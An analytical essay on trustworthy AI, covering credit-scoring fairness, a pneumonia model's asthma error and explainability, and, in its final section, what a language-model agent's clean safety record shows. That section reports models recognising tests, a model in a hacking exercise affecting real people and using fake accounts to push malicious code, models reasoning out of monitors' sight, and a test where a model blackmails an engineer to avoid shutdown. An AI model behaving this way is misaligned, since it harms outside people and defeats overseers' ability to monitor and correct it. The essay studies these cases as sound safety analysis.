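Purves and Davis held that a trustworthy institution must respond to the fact that someone is counting on it. Purves and colleagues later widened this to the morally relevant facts of the decision. The change helps in the lender's case because shareholders also count on the lender, and may want it to use model 1, while an applicant might count on it for a loan that would ruin them.

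Fairness follows quite directly from this condition. Whether applicants would repay is a relevant fact about them, and model 1 predicts it incorrectly for 30% of the minority. A lender that could discover these errors but never checks isn't responding to the facts about those applicants. It doesn't matter that the lender bears them no ill will, or that there are too few of them to affect its profits.

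Equal accuracy may not be enough, however. Purves and Davis cite Deborah Hellman's worry about *compounding injustice*. Suppose people who left school early are more likely to reoffend, and Black defendants more often left early because their schools were worse. A program that uses education to predict reoffending may then treat people worse because others treated them unfairly before, even if its predictions are accurate. A credit scorer that uses education could do the same. To discover this, the lender would need to know which facts about applicants affect the score, since comparing error rates wouldn't reveal it.

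Accountability follows partly from competence, because competent institutions correct their mistakes. Purves and Davis describe a New York prisoner who was denied parole after an algorithm's assessment relied on data with a significant error. Trade secrecy prevents people in this position from examining the algorithm to prove that an error changed the result. An institution that relies on algorithms therefore needs a clear procedure for dealing with the algorithms' failures. For the lender, this would include letting applicants challenge wrong data and making someone responsible for correcting the score.

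Transparency follows from the condition about public evidence. The lender could publish its error rates for each group and invite outside auditors to examine the model. Purves and Davis recommend regular external audits in criminal justice, and suggest a law that would let courts and police departments buy only systems that outsiders can audit. The law would still let a company keep its code from the general public. This fits Purves and colleagues' view that fairness, accountability and transparency are diagnostic criteria, and that a system could conceivably lack one of them and still be trustworthy.

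But the condition about evidence raises the same doubt as ISO's requirement of verifiability. A lender that has chosen its model carefully and treats everyone well could be trustworthy before its first audit. Purves and Davis can partly allow for this, because they borrow Jones's distinction between basic and rich trustworthiness and require evidence only for the rich kind. In the later account, however, evidence is one of three features that a trustworthy system must have.

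A better reason to include evidence is that someone with power over other people often owes them an account of how they use it. A lender that refuses every request for its error rates is failing to respond to a legitimate claim, whatever the rates are. The lender that is waiting for its first audit isn't refusing anything. On this view, publishing evidence matters because it is one of the lender's obligations, so it doesn't need a separate condition.

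### Song's network

In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song (2023) holds that current AI lacks the goodwill that trustworthiness requires, but that a *network* of AI can still be trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the designers, companies and others involved are trustworthy. In a talk, *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI* (2024), Song adds that these people must consistently fulfil their commitments out of goodwill, and that well-established social systems must govern the use of AI.

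This raises the problem of how to judge a network in which some parts do well and others badly. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, divide networks into four parts: the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal systems that deal with harm. They reject a weighted average of the parts' scores, because nobody has a principled way to set the weights or to put goodwill and accuracy on one scale. They also reject a strict ranking, in which the most important attribute settles every comparison unless the options tie on it. In the lender's case, a strict ranking that put overall accuracy first would favour model 1 for its one-point advantage, however badly it treated the minority.

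Their own method combines a ranking with minimum scores. If a network falls below the minimum on any high-priority attribute, it is untrustworthy and nothing else can compensate. If it passes them all, its value is

$$V = \sum_{j} u_j(a_j)$$

where $a_j$ is its score on attribute $j$, from 0 to 1, and $u_j$ converts that score into a value. For reliability they suggest squaring the score, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 costs 0.0925 instead of 0.05.

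Song and colleagues apply the method to two breast cancer programs. One is about 95% accurate across demographic groups, but its developers aren't open about malfunctions, the doctors lack training and no legal framework assigns liability. The other is less than 70% accurate and its doctors also lack training, but it has honest developers and good liability rules. Song and colleagues judge both networks untrustworthy, and the second more so because it fails on reliability, which they rank first.

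The method's verdict on the lender depends on how we define reliability. If the minimum is 90% overall, model 1 passes and model 2 fails by a tenth of a point, so the lender would be more untrustworthy with model 2. If the minimum is 85% for each group, only model 2 passes. The cancer example suggests that Song and colleagues would prefer the second definition, but the method doesn't require it. They propose that experts, developers and regulators agree on the minimums democratically, but they don't include loan applicants, who have the most to lose from a minimum that ignores small groups.

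Song and colleagues acknowledge that many people will think the second cancer network is better in some sense. One reply they give is that we could adjust the method's parameters to reverse the ranking. This makes the method adaptable, but suggests that we need to know which network is more trustworthy before we can set the parameters. Once a network passes the minimums, the formula also adds its values for goodwill and accuracy, which brings back the problem of how to compare them.

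### Good people in an unjust network

Kelp and Simion raise two objections to Song's original account. The first is that if trust can always end in betrayal, as Song holds, then networks must be able to betray us, which they find no more plausible than betrayal by an AI system. They seem to dismiss this possibility too quickly, since people often say that a bank or a government betrayed them, and they can demand an apology from it. The objection is stronger against a loose network of developers, doctors and courts, because it is hard to say who would apologise for all of them.

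Kelp and Simion's second objection is that a network can inflict systemic injustice, such as racism or sexism, even if everyone in it has perfect goodwill and every other part is reliable. Song's account implies that we can and should trust such a network, which they think is wrong.

The lender could easily be a case of this. Suppose nobody involved bears minority applicants any ill will. The developers want to help as many applicants as possible, the loan officers apply the scores conscientiously, and model 1 is right more than 90% of the time. But nobody has thought to compare its results for the two groups, so nobody has noticed that it is wrong about minority applicants nearly four times as often as about majority applicants.

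Song could reply that people with real goodwill would have checked. But well-meaning people often overlook things, and goodwill that guaranteed they didn't would be more than a motive. A better reply is that a good legal system would forbid the gap between the groups. The 2026 version can also require fairness, which it counts among a network's attributes. In both cases, though, a rule against injustice excludes the lender, and goodwill and reliability no longer explain the result.

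The responsiveness condition does better because it applies to the institution as a whole. A lender whose procedures would never detect the problem isn't responsive by design, however kind its staff are. Purves and Davis consider a similar case, in which some critics think the function of American law enforcement is to watch and oppress poor people of colour. Purves and Davis say that if these critics are right, their own account implies that American law enforcement isn't trustworthy, because it doesn't respond to the needs of citizens who count on it.

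The condition escapes the objection when the injustice comes from one institution, but only partly when it comes from many. Suppose every lender in a country switches to model 2 and checks it carefully. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejects then can't borrow from anyone, whereas a lender with a different model might have approved the loan. Yet each lender seems to respond properly to its own applicants. Purves and colleagues could say that the other lenders' choices are also morally relevant facts. That is reasonable, but a lender might then need its competitors' cooperation to become trustworthy.

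### The lender's trustworthiness and the model's

Two hypothetical lenders both use model 2. Lender A chose it after comparing error rates for each group, and repeats the comparison every year. Lender B bought it because it was cheap and has never checked anything. This year their applicants get identical scores. On Purves and colleagues' account, A could be trustworthy and B could not, even though they use the same model.

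This makes sense as a judgement about the lenders. A lender seldom learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so if the model became less accurate for the minority, B could keep rejecting good applicants for years without noticing. But a buyer who asks whether model 2 is trustworthy is asking about the model itself, before any lender has installed it. Purves and colleagues can answer that the AI system includes the lender's procedures, but the question is then about the model and the lender together.

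Song and colleagues are more explicit about the change, saying that only the network can be trustworthy on the goodwill view. They add that the technology might be trustworthy too on a less demanding definition, such as Simion and Kelp's, though this wouldn't be enough for a trustworthy AI system.

We could still call a model trustworthy in a derivative sense, as we call a diet healthy because it helps keep people healthy. A model would be trustworthy for scoring loans to the extent that it suits a lender that responds properly to its applicants. This would rank model 2 above model 1 before anyone bought either, and it would explain why fairness matters in a model even though a model has no obligations to anyone. It wouldn't apply to a model that someone runs alone on a laptop, because there is no institution for it to suit.

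In *Trustworthy groups and organisations* (2017), Hawley defended scepticism about trust in groups, which bears on the comparison between the lenders. If the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability matters less for organisations, B's only fault may be that it is more likely to go wrong later.

That is probably most of the difference between the lenders, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose that, by luck, model 2 stays accurate for both groups forever. B's applicants could still object that B never checked how it was treating them, and could fairly demand that it start. This complaint is about what B owes them, and it would make little sense if B were just a reliable machine for issuing loans.

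### Institutions and the four tests

Purves and colleagues' conditions can justify adding privacy to the list for a lender, because applicants are entitled to have the details of their debts kept private. The conditions give no obvious reason to add environmental well-being, since the source of the lender's electricity doesn't affect who qualifies for a loan. Song and colleagues include more of the EU's list, but partly by assigning attributes to each part of the network, and we can still ask why those attributes belong there.

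Both accounts allow the list of requirements to vary between systems. A lender and a court should respond to different facts, so the responsiveness condition predicts different requirements for each. But Purves and colleagues' account covers only systems that decide who qualifies for something. Song and colleagues cover every kind of system and set higher minimums where more is at stake. This explains why a cancer program needs more accuracy than one that screens job applications, but not why small groups of applicants should have a separate minimum.

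These accounts can most easily separate trustworthiness from reliability when the trustee is an organisation. Lender A differs from lender B in how it treats people as well as in its results. If we compare only the two models, the only difference left is how accurate each one is and for whom, unless we also accept the derivative sense.

Purves and colleagues' account avoids circularity as long as we can say which facts are morally relevant without first deciding which lenders deserve trust. Often we can, because discrimination is wrong whether or not anyone trusts the person who discriminates. But people who disagree about compounding injustice will also disagree about whether a lender that uses education in its scores is trustworthy, and the account can't settle that without a theory of justice. Song's account would be circular if it explained a trustworthy network only by the trustworthy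 people in it. Goodwill is meant to explain why those people are trustworthy, so Song's account also inherits the objections to Baier's view.

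## A pneumonia model and the value of explainability

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes why the researchers rejected their most accurate models.

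Those models were neural nets. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about a patient. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. On a second set of records, the neural nets' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

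The warning came from another method, which was less accurate than the neural nets but produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

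Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that for patients with asthma

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{intensive care}) = 0.05 \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{sent home}) = 0.20$$

The records contain only the first of these two figures, so a model trained on them predicts a 5% risk for asthmatic patients. If a hospital used the model to decide which patients to send home, it would start with those most likely to die at home.

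Testing the model on more records wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) makes this point about a later model that learned the same pattern. That model was highly accurate on the test set but would probably have badly underestimated the risk to an asthmatic patient who hadn't yet been treated.

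Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that the uncorrected model is good for health insurers. An insurer presumably wants to know how patients will do with the care they usually get, and the model predicts that well. So the same model could be trustworthy for an insurer's task but dangerous for a hospital's.

### Choosing a model that people could read

Caruana and colleagues say that the neural nets had certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the nets without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the nets because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually intensive care, for example, a net could have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also picked up the asthma pattern,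 but they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

A less accurate model has its own costs, since it misjudges more patients. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues showed that on these records the sacrifice was unnecessary. They used a type of model called a GA2M, which calculates a patient's probability of death, *p*, from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

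Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is the contribution of a pair of features. Doctors can view each contribution as a graph. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, for 46 features and 10 pairs. The team trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. The team also trained another model, on a much larger set of records, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table compares both models' AUCs with those of logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees.

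| Method | Can people read the model? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

According to a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the GA2M was as accurate as the best neural nets from the 1990s study. It had again learned the asthma pattern. In its graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care.

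An expert can correct such a model by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthmatic patients an average risk, a cautious change because their true risk may well be higher.

Being able to read a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its mistakes. The asthma graph looked wrong only because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they could have missed a mistake that fitted their expectations. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues could see the jumps but couldn't tell whether they reflected something real, such as retirement, or an accident of the data. The model that predicted returns to hospital had more than 4,000 graphs, so a dangerous one could go unnoticed because nobody looked at it.

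### Two copies of the same model

Suppose two hospitals use the same corrected pneumonia model, but one hospital's screen shows how much each feature added to the score while the other's shows only the score. The two copies seem equally trustworthy for predicting risk, because they would be right and wrong about the same patients. If both still had the asthma mistake, they would be equally dangerous, at least until someone noticed it in the graph and acted on it.

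This suggests that explainability helps people find out whether the pneumonia model is trustworthy, but isn't part of what makes it trustworthy. Explainability isn't itself evidence in the model's favour, because people who can read a model may find something good or bad. The readable rules of the 1990s were evidence against the models.

One could object that the hospitals won't stay alike for long. Even if explainability doesn't improve the model's predictions, doctors who can see that a patient's score depends heavily on asthma can overrule it. On an institutional account, which assesses the model together with the people who use it, explainability could therefore help make the whole hospital trustworthy, provided the doctors actually look at the explanations.

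Explainability can also be part of a system's task, as it is for a credit-scoring system that has to give reasons to rejected applicants. The two copies of the pneumonia model are equally trustworthy only because their task is to predict risk.

### Trusting a model that nobody can read

If explanations mainly provide evidence, other evidence might replace them. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports the argument that medical AI is in this respect like aspirin, which relieved pain long before anyone understood why.

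Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a theory of this kind of evidence, which they call *computational reliabilism*. They wrote it for computer simulations, which go through too many steps for anyone to check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

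Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether models built in different ways give the same result. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, for instance, agreed closely about when it would peak, although one predicted that 5% to 10% more people would catch it.
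- **A history of successes and failures.** Programmers reuse techniques that have worked and avoid those that haven't.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts judge whether the assumptions and results make sense. Durán and Formanek think this is usually weak evidence alone, but more important where data are scarce, as in climate science.

Researchers must also have reasons to think these sources are reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement to Goldman's theory because scientists question their own methods in practice.

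Durán and Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI in 2021. Durán and Pozzi summarise its present form, which has three kinds of indicator: a system's technical performance, its connection to established science, and its acceptance by relevant communities after scrutiny and debate. They illustrate the third with BenevolentAI, a system that searched medical research and suggested an arthritis drug, baricitinib, for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team then advised caution for those patients. The researchers could debate this without understanding how the system had found the drug.

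### Would this have caught the asthma mistake?

Technical tests alone would not have caught the asthma error, because the neural nets did well on the records. Comparing different models could even have made things worse, since the rule-based system, logistic regression and the later GA2M all predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and such agreement normally counts as good evidence. They agreed because they were all trained on records of patients who had received the same care. Durán and Formanek say that robustness analysis needs sufficiently different models, but here the researchers would have needed different data. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect it would usually be unethical.

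Expert knowledge is more promising. A doctor who suspected a problem could have given a neural net the same imaginary patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the scores. That would have revealed the mistake without anyone examining the net's inner workings. But it is hard to know which features to test. Checking 46 features one at a time is easy, but they form 1,035 pairs and far more combinations of three or more. Computational reliabilism therefore offers a way to find the asthma mistake, but readable rules made it visible without anyone having to suspect it first.

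The comparison with aspirin also fails here, because aspirin's record comes from people who took it, while the pneumonia records come from patients whose doctors decided on their care without the model. Those records therefore contain no evidence about what would happen if doctors followed the model.

### When a good record isn't enough

A good record supports trust only in conditions similar to those that produced it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, accepts this and says a system may be reliable only locally. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments successfully in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' best judgement.

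So it matters what we mean by reliability. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as frequentist, which suggests that a system is reliable if it has usually been right. Durán prefers to define reliability as a propensity to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. That seems the better definition for deciding whether to trust a system. But it means that past successes are only evidence of reliability, and we have to decide which future cases are similar enough for that evidence to apply.

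Durán and Pozzi raise two other difficulties. A cancer program can be right nearly all the time and still tell one patient with cancer that they are healthy, and the theory doesn't settle whether doctors may keep relying on it afterwards. Researchers also seldom have every relevant indicator, so they may give too much weight to the few they have, a problem Durán and Pozzi call the "tyranny of the few". An example would be a team that relies on an excellent AUC because it has no other indicator.

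It is harder to say whether even perfect reliability would make a system trustworthy. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and reported an AUC of about 0.95. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the network, it did no better than guessing. They took this as evidence that the original network had found a real pattern.

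Durán and Pozzi say that we could call this network reliable because it is accurate, but that nobody should trust its outputs, since a judge who sentenced people by the shape of their noses would violate their rights. In *Beyond transparency*, however, Durán says that computational reliabilism counts the network as *unreliable*, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that it has no information about. "Reliable" means different things in these two verdicts. If a reliable system is just one that is usually right, the lack of a scientific basis can't by itself make the network unreliable, though it is a strong reason to expect the network to fail on new photos. But even if the network never failed, and however thoroughly it was validated, a defendant could fairly object to being judged by their face.

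Durán and Pozzi in fact present computational reliabilism as an account of reliance, and leave open what trust adds to it.

### When explanations themselves are unreliable

Doctors who read a GA2M's graphs are looking at the model itself. For a neural net, researchers often use a separate program afterwards to work out which features influenced a prediction, and that program can be wrong. Durán and Pozzi point out that if researchers check it with another explanation program, they then have to ask whether the second one is right.

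Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two criteria for such explanations. The first applies to a single method, which should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two cases (each an input with its output) and $X(z)$ is the explanation of case $z$, then

$$d'(z_1, z_2) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_1), X(z_2)) < \delta$$

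$$d'(z_1, z_2) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_1), X(z_2)) > \delta'$$

Here $d'$ measures the distance between cases and $d$ the distance between explanations. The thresholds depend on the context. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second condition, since two very different patients might both be at high risk because of their age.

The other criterion compares methods. Once each method has passed the first test, methods with the same purpose should agree about the same case:

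$$d(X(z), \phi(\hat{X}(z))) < \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{X}$ is another method's explanation and $\phi$ converts it into a comparable form. The methods should also give different explanations when the cases or models differ, because methods that always agree may be agreeing for the wrong reasons.

Popular methods have failed these tests. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a prediction, looked very similar for trained networks and for networks with random settings. In another study, adding a constant to the input changed the maps even though the predictions stayed the same. In some studies, the explanations from two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, rarely agreed.

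It is easy to see why such explanations don't support trust. If a method produces much the same map whether or not a network has learned anything, the map can't tell us what the network has learned. A doctor might still find it reassuring. (The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* reports that explanations can raise, lower or have no effect on clinicians' trust.)

Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because methods can be consistent and still be wrong. Schuster and Boge acknowledge this, and say that researchers still need to find out how closely passing correlates with being correct. They also treat their criteria as necessary for trustworthy AI, which seems too strong. Replacing a bad explanation program with a good one wouldn't change the network's predictions, or how trustworthy it is for making them. The criteria are better understood as conditions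 for using explanations as evidence.

### Sorting the list

The comparison between the two hospitals gives us a way to sort the other properties on the usual lists. We can ask whether two systems that would do a task identically in every possible case could differ in the property. If they could, the property isn't part of being trustworthy for that task, though it may be evidence of trustworthiness or belong to the people around the system. If they couldn't, it may be part of being trustworthy, depending on what people are entitled to from the system. Someone like Baier would reject this method, because two people can behave identically from different motives, but it works for accounts on which a machine's trustworthiness depends on what it would do.

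| Property | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Part of trustworthiness | A model that misjudges risk does its job worse, whether or not anyone notices |
| Robustness | Part of trustworthiness | People rely on a system for future cases, which may differ from past ones |
| Safety and security | Part of trustworthiness | A system that could easily injure someone or fall to an attacker is less worthy of trust even before it happens |
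| Validation, audits and traceability | Evidence | Testing one of two identical models doesn't make it better than the other |
| Explainability | Usually a source of evidence | It becomes part of trustworthiness where explaining is part of the task |
| Other transparency | Depends on the account | Publishing test results provides evidence, but hiding that a caller is a machine could break a commitment to honesty |
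| Fairness | Depends on the account | Institutional accounts include it because people have a claim to it, but a function account includes it only if the system's function requires it |
| Privacy | Depends on the account | A leaking model can predict perfectly, so the reason to include privacy must come from a commitment, a function or patients' rights |
| Human oversight | Depends on the account | It can make a hospital more trustworthy without changing the model |
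| Accountability | Depends on the account | Only people and organisations can compensate someone, so it counts if they are part of what we assess |
| Environmental well-being | Depends on the account | It could matter to a virtuous company or one that has promised clean power, but not to a model's predictions |

The first three placings are the least controversial, since nearly every account requires some form of competence. The evidence row is more open to dispute. Durán describes the indicators as conferring reliability, and testing does often lead to a more reliable model, but the improvement comes from developers fixing the faults they find. Purves and colleagues would also object, because they make public evidence a condition of trustworthiness.

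Fairness overlaps with accuracy more than the table suggests, since the uncorrected pneumonia model's mistake would have harmed one group in particular.

Lists of principles for medical AI raise similar questions. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, a report on an expert workshop, mentions the FUTURE-AI initiative, whose principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Universality, if it means working well in different hospitals, belongs with robustness. Usability is harder to place. If doctors keep misreading a screen, patients get the wrong treatment even though the model's predictions are no less accurate. Whether this makes the system less trustworthy depends on whether its task is only to calculate a risk or also to communicate it to doctors.

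## A language model with a good safety record

Suppose a company has used a language model as an agent for a year. The model can run programs, read files and send messages, and it has never done anything seriously harmful. The company now wants to put it in charge of the payroll. The model's record is some evidence that it can be trusted with this job, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the model did no serious harm.

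A language model may have a good safety record because it is disposed to behave well. It may instead have been unable to do serious harm, because it lacked the skill or had no access to anything important. Or people may have been watching it. They may have stopped its harmful actions in time, or the model may behave well only when it seems to be under observation.

A clean record does rule some things out. If a model did serious harm in 1% of its sessions, and the sessions were independent, the chance of 1,000 clean sessions in a row would be

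$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

So the company can be fairly sure that its model isn't like that. But for any two explanations *A* and *B* of a record *R*,

$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(B \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

A good disposition, a lack of ability and close supervision would each make a clean record very likely. When *A* and *B* make a clean record equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the record leaves the odds between them unchanged. Another thousand sessions of the same kind wouldn't help. The company needs to know what the model would do if it could cause harm and saw no sign of being watched.

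In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI system could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". The company can't safely create one as a test, since it would have to give the model a real chance to steal the payroll. Developers therefore use simulations, which a capable model may recognise.

### A score of zero

This happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% on the company's existing tests for misalignment (roughly, acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system). According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded in a pre-release audit by altering the model's internal activity to make it less inclined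 to treat a situation as a test. This is a good way to distinguish between two of the explanations, because a model that behaves well only in tests should behave worse after the change.

A similar question came up in 2026, after the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had internet access and had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because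 the models detected that they were being tested.

A record can also look cleaner than it is because nobody has searched it properly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems belonging to outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

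### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about the possible reasons for a good record. It says the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. It also makes claims about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

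METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

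The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

Which explanation they accepted matters a great deal. A ten-year-old who can't reach the pedals has never crashed the family car, but that isn't a reason to hand over the keys at seventeen. The teenager may turn out to be a careful driver, but the parents can't tell from the earlier record.

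A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is

$$\text{risk} = m \times c \times f$$

where *m* is the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, *c* is the chance that a misaligned model is capable of catastrophic harm, and *f* is the chance that the safeguards then fail. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | *m* | *c* | *f* | Risk now | Risk from a successor with *c* = 0.5 |
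|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Model B | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Models A and B are equally safe today. A is safe because it can't do much, so its successor is fifty times as dangerous even with the same disposition and safeguards. B is already capable, and is safe because it is probably well disposed.

B's successor may not inherit that disposition, since a new model goes through new training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The developer can draw on its experience with earlier models, which it couldn't do for a system with no history, but it has to assume that the new training worked in a similar way.

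Limited capabilities are also a weaker reason for confidence than they used to be. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from automated research were low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

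Supervision may become less effective too. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking may now happen without appearing in that text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So if the payroll company's clean year depended on people reading what the model wrote, the same people might catch fewer problems with the next version.

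### Training on the test and training on reasons

That leaves the model's disposition, which developers try to shape through training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. They started with tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma and give it a chance to misbehave. In one, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

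The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across the three tests. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, in which it more often explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
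| A larger set of these cases with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every example behind the 15% figure showed an assistant refusing to misbehave in a situation very similar to the tests, so it is surprising that they helped so little. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, the team generated the answers with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, then removed the instructions before training.

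The advice is much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. In one example, someone responsible for a power grid's security asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to disrupt without a person's approval. Claude declines to give a number, suggests ways to think about the decision and says that the grid's operators and executives should be involved.

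The quality of the advice mattered more than the topic. Claude rewrote each answer to better match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the team skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%.

Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's audit. Anthropic's released models showed the same difference. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. So there are at least two explanations for Sonnet 4.5's good test results, its training on similar cases and its ability to recognise tests, and neither gives much reassurance about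 the payroll.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments on smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training.

These results are encouraging, but Kutasov and colleagues ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and their audits cover a limited range of situations. They say they can't rule out harmful behaviour their tests don't detect. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

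Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both views can be right, because well-chosen training can carry over even if training fails to do so in many other cases. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some evidence for optimism in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already identified these problems and built ways to measure them, so the results offer a company little reassurance about problems nobody has noticed.

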